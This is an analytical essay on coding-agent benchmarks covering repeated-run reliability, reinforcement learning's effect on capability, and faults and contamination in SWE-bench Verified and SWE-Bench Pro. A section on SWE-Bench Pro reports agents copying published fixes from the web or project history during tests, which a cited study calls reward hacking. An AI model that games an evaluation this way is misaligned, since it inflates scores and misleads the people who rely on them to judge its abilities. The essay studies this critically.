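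GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, models from two generations, both answered in a single response at high reasoning effort. Sol passed 58 of its 85 runs and Astra passed 70. Astra gained 14 passes across six tasks and lost one on each of two others. Eleven of the 14 were on tasks that Sol had solved at least once. The other three were on a plate-bending problem without any ready-made helper functions, which Sol had never solved.

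The gain appears to be mostly in reliability, but there was also more room to improve there. Sol had solved seven tasks on some attempts but not all, which left room for 17 more passes, and Astra gained 11 of them. The two tasks that Sol had never solved left room for ten more, and Astra gained three. Astra's success on the plate-bending task probably does show that it can solve a problem Sol could not, because Sol failed all ten attempts at it across the two harnesses. However, one task out of 17 is limited evidence.

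### Twenty attempts at business tasks

The largest set of repeated runs among these studies covers customer and employee support rather than programming. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to an application. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses tools that change a database. It passes only if the database ends up in exactly the right state, and in 30 tasks its final reply must also meet certain requirements. Each model made 20 attempts at every task.

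| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 15.5% | 222 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 67 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 | 68 |

Kimi K3 ranked first by pass@20, the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts, but only sixth by pass@1 and by pass^20, the share solved on all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra ranked eleventh by pass@20, fifth by pass@1 and second by pass^20. The ranking depends on the measure, so a company's best choice of model could depend on whether it can retry failed attempts.

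The two counts on the right are safer to use than pass^20. The unbiased formula for 20 attempts gives zero for any task with even one failure, which would make weak models hard to tell apart, so Li and colleagues deliberately use a shortcut that raises each task's success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes then adds 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a full success. Kimi K3's published pass^20 is 17.6%, although it solved only 68 tasks, or 13.4% of the benchmark, on every attempt. Claude Opus 5's published 47.5% equals the share of tasks it solved on every attempt, although it solved another 160 on some attempts, so the paper may not have applied the same formula to every model.

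The share of tasks solved at least once and the average success rate on those tasks both contributed to the 34-point rise in pass@1 from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. The share grew by a factor of 1.41, and the success rate grew by a factor of 1.47, from 57% to 84%. At least 116 tasks went from no successes in 20 attempts to one or more.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more consistent than GPT-5.6 Sol, in failure as well as in success. Astra gave the same result in all 20 attempts on 378 of the 507 tasks, compared with 149 for Sol. The number of tasks solved every time nearly tripled, and the number never solved more than doubled. Pass@1 alone would not reveal this change, because it fell by only 3.6 points and the confidence intervals overlap.

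Some of that may be an artefact. Li and colleagues count API errors and other technical faults as failures, and a fault that hits the same task every time would make the task look beyond the agent's reach. The simulated user is a language model (GPT-5.4-mini) that words its replies differently each time, so part of the variation between attempts comes from the simulated user rather than the agent.

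Vague instructions are another source of inconsistency. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* examines this on desktop tasks, where a GPT-5 agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. Removing the randomness in how models choose their words raised pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all of three attempts, by about five points for two small models and lowered it by about six for a third, so that randomness is only part of the problem. Rewriting the instructions to state what the checking script would look for raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61.2% to 67.3%. A benchmark that clarifies its task descriptions between versions could therefore raise reliability scores by several points with no change in the models.

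### Does reinforcement learning add solutions or repeat them?

Much of the recent training of coding models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check grades each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This should improve reliability on tasks the model already solves sometimes. It is less clear how it could extend the range of tasks the model can solve, since a task it never solves gives training no successful attempts to reinforce.

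*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, tested this by comparing models before and after such training, across several model families and training algorithms, on benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had the higher pass@k when k was small, but the original (base) models overtook them when k was large. The researchers also measured how likely the base models were to generate the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already have produced them. In their view, this kind of training helps a model find good solutions more often but keeps it within the limits of the base model. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, can add new ways of reasoning.

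An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Out of 100 tasks, a base model has a 30% chance of solving each of 70, a 2% chance of solving each of another 20, and no chance on the rest. Training raises the 30% to 80%, but the model now uses only its most common methods, so the 2% falls to zero. Pass@1 rises by 35 points, from 21% to 56%, even though the model can no longer solve 20 of the tasks it sometimes solved before. From nine attempts onwards, the base model solves more tasks than the trained model, and with 100 attempts it solves 87 to the trained model's 70.

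Some researchers replied that the limit comes from how models are trained. As its title indicates, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can overcome the limit if it follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier tasks to harder ones. This is plausible because a model that can't solve a hard task may occasionally solve an easier version of it. Once training has made that success common, the model may also have a small chance of solving the hard task, which would give training some successes to reinforce. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which the curriculum paper cites, rewards correct solutions that the model rarely produces, as its title suggests, so that training doesn't merely reinforce the solutions it already favors.

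Another objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. On a mathematics test that checks only the final answer, a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and this helps the base model at large k. The problem matters less for programming, because it is much harder to pass a full set of hidden tests by guessing.

Whether training lets a model solve new tasks probably depends on what counts as being able to solve one. A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts almost any model could write almost any program, and training couldn't add anything. With a realistic number of attempts, the distinction between what a model can solve and how reliably it solves it depends on the length of the task. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task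 about once in a million attempts, and in practice no tester would see it succeed. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, without teaching the model anything it never did before, it completes the task 36% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at each step, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the benchmark shows a newly solved task. Their result may therefore be correct and still put little limit on what reinforcement learning can do for long coding tasks.

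Li and colleagues came close to supplying evidence on agents. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, using their own checks as the reward, and its pass@1 on Thinkingbox rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Before training, it had solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 7% on all 20, so it could have improved a lot just by becoming more consistent. But the table of pass@20 and pass^20 includes only the model before training, so the nine-point gain could support either side of the dispute.

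### What the runs of both models would have to show

To split a jump into its parts, a tester has to run the old and new models several times on the same tasks, with the same harness and settings, and record the successes for each task. The tester can then group the tasks by whether the old model never, sometimes or always solved them. If the new model's extra passes are all on tasks the old model sometimes solved, the jump is a gain in reliability. If they are all on tasks the old model never solved, the jump is a gain in the range of tasks the model can solve. Most jumps will probably contain some of each, and the tester can count the passes from each group. The tester also needs to count lost passes, because a newer model can do worse on some tasks while its average rises.

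Five runs per model are hardly enough to establish this for any single task. Suppose the old model fails all five and the new one succeeds three times. If the two were equally good, there would be an 8% chance that all three successes came from the new model. With four successes, the chance would be 2%. With 20 runs per model, five successes for the new model and none for the old are fairly convincing, again at about 2%. But a benchmark has hundreds of tasks, and some will meet any such threshold by luck. Running the old model a second time on the tasks it never solved would show how many.

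Gains in reliability are better tested across all the tasks together. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in each task's success count by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. This test can detect a general shift from one success in three attempts to two in three, even if no task is solved on all three.

Published results seldom show how often a model solves each task. Most reports give a single run, an average over several runs or the best of several, and according to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, none of these captures how reliably an agent handles each task. SWE Atlas follows the Claude Opus models from 4.1 to 4.7 over eight months and finds an improvement with every release, but it reports only pass@1 for that series, on 30 tasks of each kind. Thinkingbox gives the number of tasks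 solved on every attempt and the number solved on none, but doesn't identify them. Only the finite element study gives the number of successes on each task for both an older and a newer model, and it has 17 tasks.

Cost is one likely reason. One set of SWE-Bench Pro runs capped spending at $2 per attempt. At that cap, 20 attempts at all 731 tasks would cost about $29,000 for each model. The old model may also no longer be available. Hamdi and colleagues had to finish their DeepSeek V4 Flash runs with other hosting companies because the first one withdrew the model partway through.

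## SWE-bench Verified: from 2% to near the ceiling

In October 2023, the best published score on SWE-bench, whose format SWE-Bench Pro follows, was 2%. By September 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of those tasks, was 97%. The tasks, the harness and the tester all changed between the two scores. If OpenAI is right about the faults in the benchmark, some of the latest scores are also higher than a model should be able to reach legitimately.

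| Date | Model | Score | Tasks | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | original set, 2,294 | none, one response per task |
| Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | 16% | original set | Agentless |
| Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | Verified, 500 | Agentless |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | Verified, 477 of the 500 | OpenAI's own runs |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Verified, 500 | Anthropic's own runs |
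| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Verified, 500 | Anthropic's own runs |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Verified, 500 | Anthropic's own runs |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | Verified, 500 | mini-SWE-agent, run by Vals AI |

### Which steps compare like with like

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) took its tasks from 12 Python projects. Claude 2 had to write each patch in one response, using files picked by a keyword search, rather than work as an agent that could run code. In about 65% of tasks, the search found none of the files that the human fix had changed. More than half of Claude 2's patches were unusable because the standard patching program could not apply them. But poor search explains only a little of the low score. Claude 2 reached only 4.8% when given the right files, and 5.9% when shown only the lines around the fix.

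Harnesses made a large difference over the next year. In August 2024, OpenAI noted that GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based setup to 28.3% with the CodeR harness.

GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2% without a better model or harness, because the set of tasks changed. OpenAI had hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI discarded it if even one of them saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified come from the remainder. They are easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the discarded tasks probably included many that no agent could pass.

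Several things changed at once between the GPT-4o and GPT-5 results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks, and describes leaving out tasks that don't run reliably as fairly common practice. If the other 23 were counted as failures, GPT-5's score would fall from 74.9% to about 71.5%. Codesota's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists a score of 80.9% for that model, but independent testers got a lower one. A chart from the SWE-bench team's own leaderboard, reproduced by the developer Simon Willison, shows 76.8%.

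Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) is the best like-for-like series of results. Vals AI, an independent testing company, ran nearly all the models in it on the same 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose only tool is a command line. It also grouped the results by how long OpenAI's annotators thought a developer would need to complete each task. The table omits the group above four hours because it contains only three tasks.

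| Model | All 500 | Under 15 min (194) | 15 min to 1 h (261) | 1 to 4 h (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 90% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

The score rose by 28 points from GPT-5 to Opus 5, about half the rise on SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain in log-odds was 2.7, slightly more than on SWE-Bench Pro. Reasoning effort varies across this series because Vals AI uses each provider's default settings. Longer runs can't fully explain the rise, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol used fewer tokens per task than GPT-5 (512,000 against 575,000).

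The harness still affects the score. Vals AI measured 82.6% for GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Epoch AI changed its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores improved so much that it now leaves the older results out of its default graph.

### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create. Progress had slowed to six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the tasks. It had engineers review the 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every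 problem they reported.

The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) faulty. In 49 of them, the tests required details of one particular solution and rejected others that worked. In another 26, the tests checked for things the task description didn't specify. The other seven had various faults.

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. A user complains that pylint's diagram tool ignores type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. The human programmer fixed this with the help of a new function called `get_annotation`. The complaint doesn't mention that name, but the test file imports it. If an agent solves the problem with a function called anything else, the test file crashes before it has tested any behaviour. (SWE-Bench Pro's interface lists such names.)

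The example of tests that are too wide comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. According to the task description, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The original change fixed this and two other reported problems, and also made the function work when p is not prime. The hidden tests cover all of these changes. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other changes.

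### A ceiling of 84%

If nobody can honestly pass the 82 faulty tasks, and all the others are sound, the highest honest score is

$$\frac{500-82}{500} = 83.6\%.$$

At the time of the audit, no published score exceeded the limit of 418 tasks. Opus 4.5's 80.9% is about 405 tasks. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged about 470, so it must have passed at least 52 of the other 82. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives Mythos 5 an average of 95.5% over five trials, which requires passing at least about 60 of those 82. Opus 5 solved 485 tasks in Vals AI's test, including at least 67 of the 82.

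Sixteen models from eight companies score above 83.6% in Vals AI's table. One of these models, an open Qwen model with only 27 billion parameters, scores 86.0%. Either these models have information about the tasks that the descriptions leave out, or many of the 82 tasks can be passed after all.

### Did the models remember the answers?

Contamination is an obvious possible explanation because the projects are public and developers train models on public code. Jimenez and colleagues tested for it in 2023 by comparing tasks from before and after the start of that year. Given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, and only GPT-4 showed a marked difference. They took this as a good sign, but scores were so low that the comparison could hardly have revealed much. It also can't be used for current models, because every task now predates the end of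 their training data.

OpenAI used a more direct method. For each of the 500 tasks, it gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests, and had it prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after every reply. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. When a reply revealed a lot, a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not given away the answer.

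All three models reproduced details of some tasks. In the most convincing published example, the prompt contained a task's ID but nothing about its content, and Gemini produced the bug report's main points and the exact correction to a rule for valid usernames. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact new condition in a Django login function, but the prompt had revealed half of the two-line fix by saying that the function shouldn't query the database "when username is None". Opus 4.5 quoted lines of code that the human fix deletes, which shows it had memorised the project's source code, but an agent attempting the task can read those lines anyway.

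The probe shows that the models had already seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks showed strong contamination, or how the models scored with and without those tasks.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and the model included it. This information seems to come from Django's release notes, so the model could have picked it up without seeing the benchmark. A human Django expert might have known it too, but such knowledge wouldn't help with a feature that nobody has written yet. If all 31 tasks are among the 82 faulty ones, they alone would raise the attainable score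 to 89.8%.

Anthropic examined its own models in April 2026 and concluded that memorisation does not explain Mythos Preview's improvement. A Claude model compared every patch with the human fix and estimated the probability that the patch was memorised, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second check looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which any compared model's attempt looked suspicious, and rescored the models. At its reference setting, this removed 8 to 15% of the tasks on each of three SWE-bench variants, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

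This is good evidence about the lead over Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence about the scores above 84%. A model that has memorised the name `edit_only` and writes the rest itself produces a patch that doesn't look copied. Anthropic doesn't say how many of OpenAI's faulty tasks its filter removed. It found signs of memorisation on all three variants, and acknowledged that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder suspicious tasks.

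But seeing a task in training doesn't necessarily raise a model's score much. Most question-and-answer pairs of CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, appeared in Mythos Preview's training data. When Anthropic altered 100 questions or charts so that the right answers changed, Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered versions than on the originals. Researchers could run a similar experiment on SWE-bench Verified by replacing the unstated names in the tests with others that programmers find equally natural. A model that relied on memory would then do much worse.

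### Guesses and merely difficult tasks

A model can also pass a faulty test by guessing well. In the pylint task, the test file imports `get_annotation` together with an existing function, `get_visibility`, so a programmer who followed the project's habits might well choose the right name, and OpenAI concedes that some models might too. A thorough agent working on `nthroot_mod` might also try other inputs, notice that the function fails when p is not prime, and fix that too. Models that are better at imitating a project's style, or that do more than the user asked, will pass more such tasks. These are real abilities, even if the benchmark wasn't meant to measure them.

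OpenAI called the 82 tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so it did not claim that all of them were impossible. The audit covered tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of the 82 in many of its 64 runs. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing the right name on each of the 82 tasks. It would pass about 25 of them in an average run. A later model with an 80% chance would pass about 66, which would raise its score on the whole benchmark by about eight points even if it found no sound task easier.

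In an earlier review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated a much lower number of faulty tasks. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five agents on the leaderboard had solved and judged 14 invalid by deliberately strict standards. They estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark was faulty, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. Opus 5 scored ten tasks above even the higher figure, so it can evidently pass at least some tasks that careful reviewers would call invalid.

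### Objections to the audit

OpenAI has a commercial interest here, since a Claude model from its competitor Anthropic held the top score when OpenAI advised other companies to stop reporting the benchmark. But OpenAI had released SWE-bench Verified itself, and it says it first noticed contamination in its own models. Anthropic also found signs of memorisation. OpenAI later criticised SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it had recommended, estimating that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Self-interest is therefore probably not the main explanation for the audit's result, but the article describes only a few of the 82 tasks, so outsiders can't use it to check the rest.

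How OpenAI chose the tasks is a more serious problem. It audited only tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, didn't pass consistently. Faulty tasks are bound to be common among those, so it would be wrong to apply the 59.4% rate to all 500. The ceiling calculation avoids this error by counting only the 82 faulty tasks OpenAI found. The 362 tasks it didn't audit are clearly passable, since o3 passed them consistently.

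But OpenAI reports no comparable review of the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Three developers had approved each of the 82 faulted tasks in 2024, so what reviewers call a fault depends a good deal on how many of them look and how closely. If six engineers had also found faults in, say, a third of the 362, that would show that a model can often pass a task despite such faults, and 84% would be a poor estimate of the ceiling.

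## SWE-Bench Pro: from 23% to 80% in eight months

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in July, in the same article that gave the figures of 23.3% and 80.3%. Different companies had measured the two scores, using different harnesses and limits. With looser limits, GPT-5's starting score would have been above 40%.

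### Where the two scores come from

The 23% is GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort. Scale AI published it with the benchmark in September 2025, after running every model with the same prompt in SWE-Agent, an open-source harness. The margin of error is about three points at 95% confidence.

OpenAI doesn't name the model that scored 80.3%. It is very probably Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic reported exactly that figure for it on 9 June 2026, averaged over five trials at maximum effort. Anthropic describes the setup only as its standard configuration for these benchmarks.

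The table separates Scale AI's runs from those of the models' developers.

| Model | Scale AI's runs | Developer's own runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort, tight limits | 23.3% | |
| GPT-5, high effort, loose limits | 41.8% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | 77.8% |
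| Claude Mythos 5 | | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | 89.9% |

Most of Scale AI's scores, and the one for Opus 5.5, come from a collection kept by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. By September 2026, no model on Scale AI's public leaderboard had scored above 62%, but none of Anthropic's models after Opus 4.6 were on it. The leaderboard also isn't fully uniform, because GPT-5.4 and Muse Spark 1.1 ran in mini-SWE-agent, while most other models ran in SWE-Agent.

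The developers' scores rose unevenly. Opus 4.6 scored less than two points higher than Opus 4.5, and then Mythos Preview scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 scored almost nine points lower than Mythos Preview. So part of the rise coincides with a new class of model, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners.

### GPT-5 rarely got as far as a patch

The 23.3% comes from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. The later runs allowed 250 turns and had no cost limit, according to the benchmark's project page. Claude Sonnet 4 gained even more from this change than GPT-5 did, rising from 17.6% to 42.7%. Deng and colleagues first wrote that all models stayed "below 25%" and later changed the figure to 45%.

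The failed runs show why the limits mattered so much. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 categorize several models' failures. GPT-5 itself had 541 failed runs at high effort under the tight limits. In 394 of them, more than half the benchmark's 731 tasks, it never submitted a patch. GPT-5 attributed nearly all of those 394 to poor use of the harness's tools. Sonnet 4 also submitted no patch in more than half of its failed runs, mostly because it filled its context window or got stuck in a loop. The counts aren't fully reliable (GPT-4o has 789 failures on 731 tasks), but the pattern for GPT-5 is too strong to be a counting error.

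The original score therefore reflects whether GPT-5 could finish in 50 turns with SWE-Agent's tools more than whether it could write the code. The higher score of 41.8% is also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-5 scored 36.3% in an earlier set of runs without the tight limits, and Scale AI doesn't explain the 5.5-point difference.

### The same model in another harness

CAIS tested models in Terminus-2, a harness with only a command line, and also ran OpenAI's models in Codex. It compared the results with the scores the developers had reported.

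| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | | 53.4% |

Codex raised scores by 12 to 15 points for the small GPT models and by only four for the large one. The Claude models, using the bare command line, roughly matched or beat their scores in Anthropic's own tests. CAIS found the largest gap, 25 points, for GPT-5, but does not give the two scores it compared.

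The two improvements can be compared even without those scores. If GPT-5 scores 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and GPT-5.4 scores only four points higher, then the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is 21 points smaller in Codex. A tester using Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, would therefore see a much larger jump than one using Codex. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 to work with tools like those in Codex, and GPT-5.4 depends on them less.

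For Claude models, the harness seems to matter less. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) compares results for Opus 4.5 in four harnesses. The scores range from 45.9% in SWE-Agent (Scale AI's result) to 51.8% in Auggie. Joobandi works for Augment Code, which makes Auggie, so Auggie's first place deserves some suspicion. But Claude Code and Cursor also scored about four points above SWE-Agent, and Anthropic itself reports 51.6% for the model.

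### What the steady trend predicts

Two doublings of the time horizon in eight months, with METR's slope, add between 0.8 and 1.4 to the log-odds. The predicted score depends heavily on where one starts:

| Starting point for GPT-5 | Start | Predicted after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, tight limits | 23.3% | 40% to 55% |
| Scale AI, loose limits | 41.8% | 62% to 74% |
| 23.3% plus CAIS's 25 points | about 48% | 68% to 79% |

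This is rough arithmetic done after the fact. The trend misses the observed 80.3% by at least 25 points if it starts from 23.3%, but by as little as one point if it starts from 48%.

The third starting point is the least certain, because the 25 points don't transfer exactly. They are the difference CAIS measured between Terminus-2 and Codex, and Scale AI used neither. CAIS also allowed 100 minutes per task, while Scale AI limited turns and spending, so some of the gain from Codex may overlap with the gain from looser limits. The 80% score also belongs to a Claude model, which did not use Codex. Still, a second estimate is similar. GPT-5 scored 41.8% in SWE-Agent with loose limits, and Opus 4.5 scored about six points higher in Anthropic's tests than in Scale AI's. If GPT-5 would also have gained six points in OpenAI's own tests, its starting score would be about 48%.

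The eight months are also debatable. They are roughly the time between the publication of the two scores, but METR's trend follows release dates, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ten months before Mythos 5. At the same pace, ten months allow 2.5 doublings, which would raise a score of 41.8% to between 66% and 81%, and one of 48% to between 72% and 84%. Both ranges include 80.3%, though the first only just does. Ordinary progress and a starting score that was much too low could therefore account for the whole rise. But that doesn't show that ordinary progress was the cause, and there is good evidence that other factors contributed to some high scores on this benchmark.

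### Agents that looked up the fix

Every public task in SWE-Bench Pro is a change that a programmer has already made, so the finished code is on the web. The task environments that Scale AI distributed also contained the project's full history, including the commit with the fix. An agent with a command line can search the web or the project history for the answer. This is answer retrieval, which, unlike contamination, happens during the test.

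Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer, measured how often this happens. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read all 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, without telling it which ones had passed. In 57% of the runs, the auditor judged that the agent had found the merged change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, the agent had found the fix in the project's history. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

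Jain then reran the benchmark with the project's history removed until grading and the agent's network access limited to package registries. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point.

The 63% is a share of the 87.1% of tasks that Opus 4.8 passed, so it amounts to 55% of the benchmark, or about 400 tasks. If all of those passes had depended on copying, the score would have fallen by 55 points. It fell by 14, so Opus 4.8 could apparently solve about three quarters of the copied tasks by itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an unnamed frontier model. The model had copied the published fix on 351 tasks it passed, and it still passed 237 of them with GitHub blocked. The other 114 tasks are 16% of the benchmark.

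Copying matters more for comparisons over time, because newer models did it more. Jain's clearest example is SWE-bench Multilingual, a related set of 300 tasks. With open access, the score rose 15 points, from 76.3% for Opus 4.6 to 91.2% for Opus 4.8. With closed access, it rose only six, from 76.1% to 82.0%. Retrieval therefore produced about three fifths of the apparent progress between the two models. Open access raised Opus 4.8's score most at maximum effort, by nine points, compared with four or five at the three lowest settings. OpenAI's models lost at most four points on the same benchmark when access was closed.

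One reason to be careful with this study is that Cursor has its own benchmark, built from private code, and the result supports the company's case for such benchmarks. But Cursor's own model lost the most on SWE-Bench Pro, and a company would be unlikely to invent that. Jain doesn't give an error rate for the auditor, though the drop in scores doesn't depend on the auditor. Closing the network also removes legitimate help such as online documentation, so copying may account for slightly less than the full 14 points. Agents also tried to copy more often when told to keep working without stopping.

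The harness probably matters too. Morph says a user of mini-SWE-agent reported that Opus 4.6 exploited the project's history on 21 of 100 tasks. This could be consistent with Jain's finding that the model gained less than a point from open access, since it might have solved those tasks anyway. SWE-Agent left the history in place but kept it out of its file listings, so GPT-5 probably got little help from it in 2025.

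Subtracting 14 points from Mythos 5's 80.3% would probably be a mistake. Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.8 was 69.2%, below the 73.0% that Cursor got with everything closed. Either Anthropic had already restricted access in some way, or its harness got less out of the model. Developers don't all follow the same rules. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), for example, reports SWE-Bench Pro results from an environment that its developers had altered so that agents couldn't read the answer in the history. Two developers' scores may therefore differ by ten points or more just because only one of them blocked access to the answers.

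Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, in its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The change raised GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 to 76 points on the index, moving it ahead of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

### The audit of July 2026

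OpenAI's audit began with an automatic filter that used each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents examined the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

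Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder gives the example of an Open Library task whose description asks for one space where the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Other tests are too narrow or too wide, in the same ways as in SWE-bench Verified.

A model can score 80%, or 90% like Opus 5.5, even if 30% of the tasks are broken, partly because "broken" doesn't always mean impossible. OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests check too little, which makes them easier to pass than they should be. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Excluding these tasks leaves about 170 broken ones by the agent review's count and 180 by the engineers'. If no model could pass any of those, the highest possible score would be 77% or 75%, respectively.

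Mythos 5's average of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, roughly 26 to 36 above the limit. Opus 5.5 is nearly 100 tasks above it. In Cursor's results, Opus 4.8 solved 637 tasks in the open environment, which is above the limit, and 534 in the closed one, which is below it. This fits with copying, since a copied fix passes a faulty test as easily as a sound one. But one pair of scores is weak evidence, and the other explanations for impossible-looking scores on SWE-bench Verified, such as good guesses and remembered fixes, apply here too.

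The limit itself is uncertain. Engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so nobody on OpenAI's side checked the other 445 in the same depth. Some faults are in the marking software rather than the tasks. Morph describes a July 2026 report that, in one way of running the benchmark, tests that took longer than 60 seconds could time out and count as failures without any visible error. A model can therefore lose points for reasons unrelated to its code.

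Faulty tasks can therefore push a score up or down. They affect strong models more, because a weak model would fail most of these tasks even if the tests were correct, while faulty tasks make up a large share of a strong model's failures.

### Two repaired versions

Two groups have tried to fix the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues made SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which blocks the sites where programmers publish code, hides leftover test material and corrects 102 tasks. They took the corrections from public complaints and earlier audits, including OpenAI's. Dan and colleagues report that with the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, its pass rate fell by 23 percentage points, more than Composer's did in Cursor's test.

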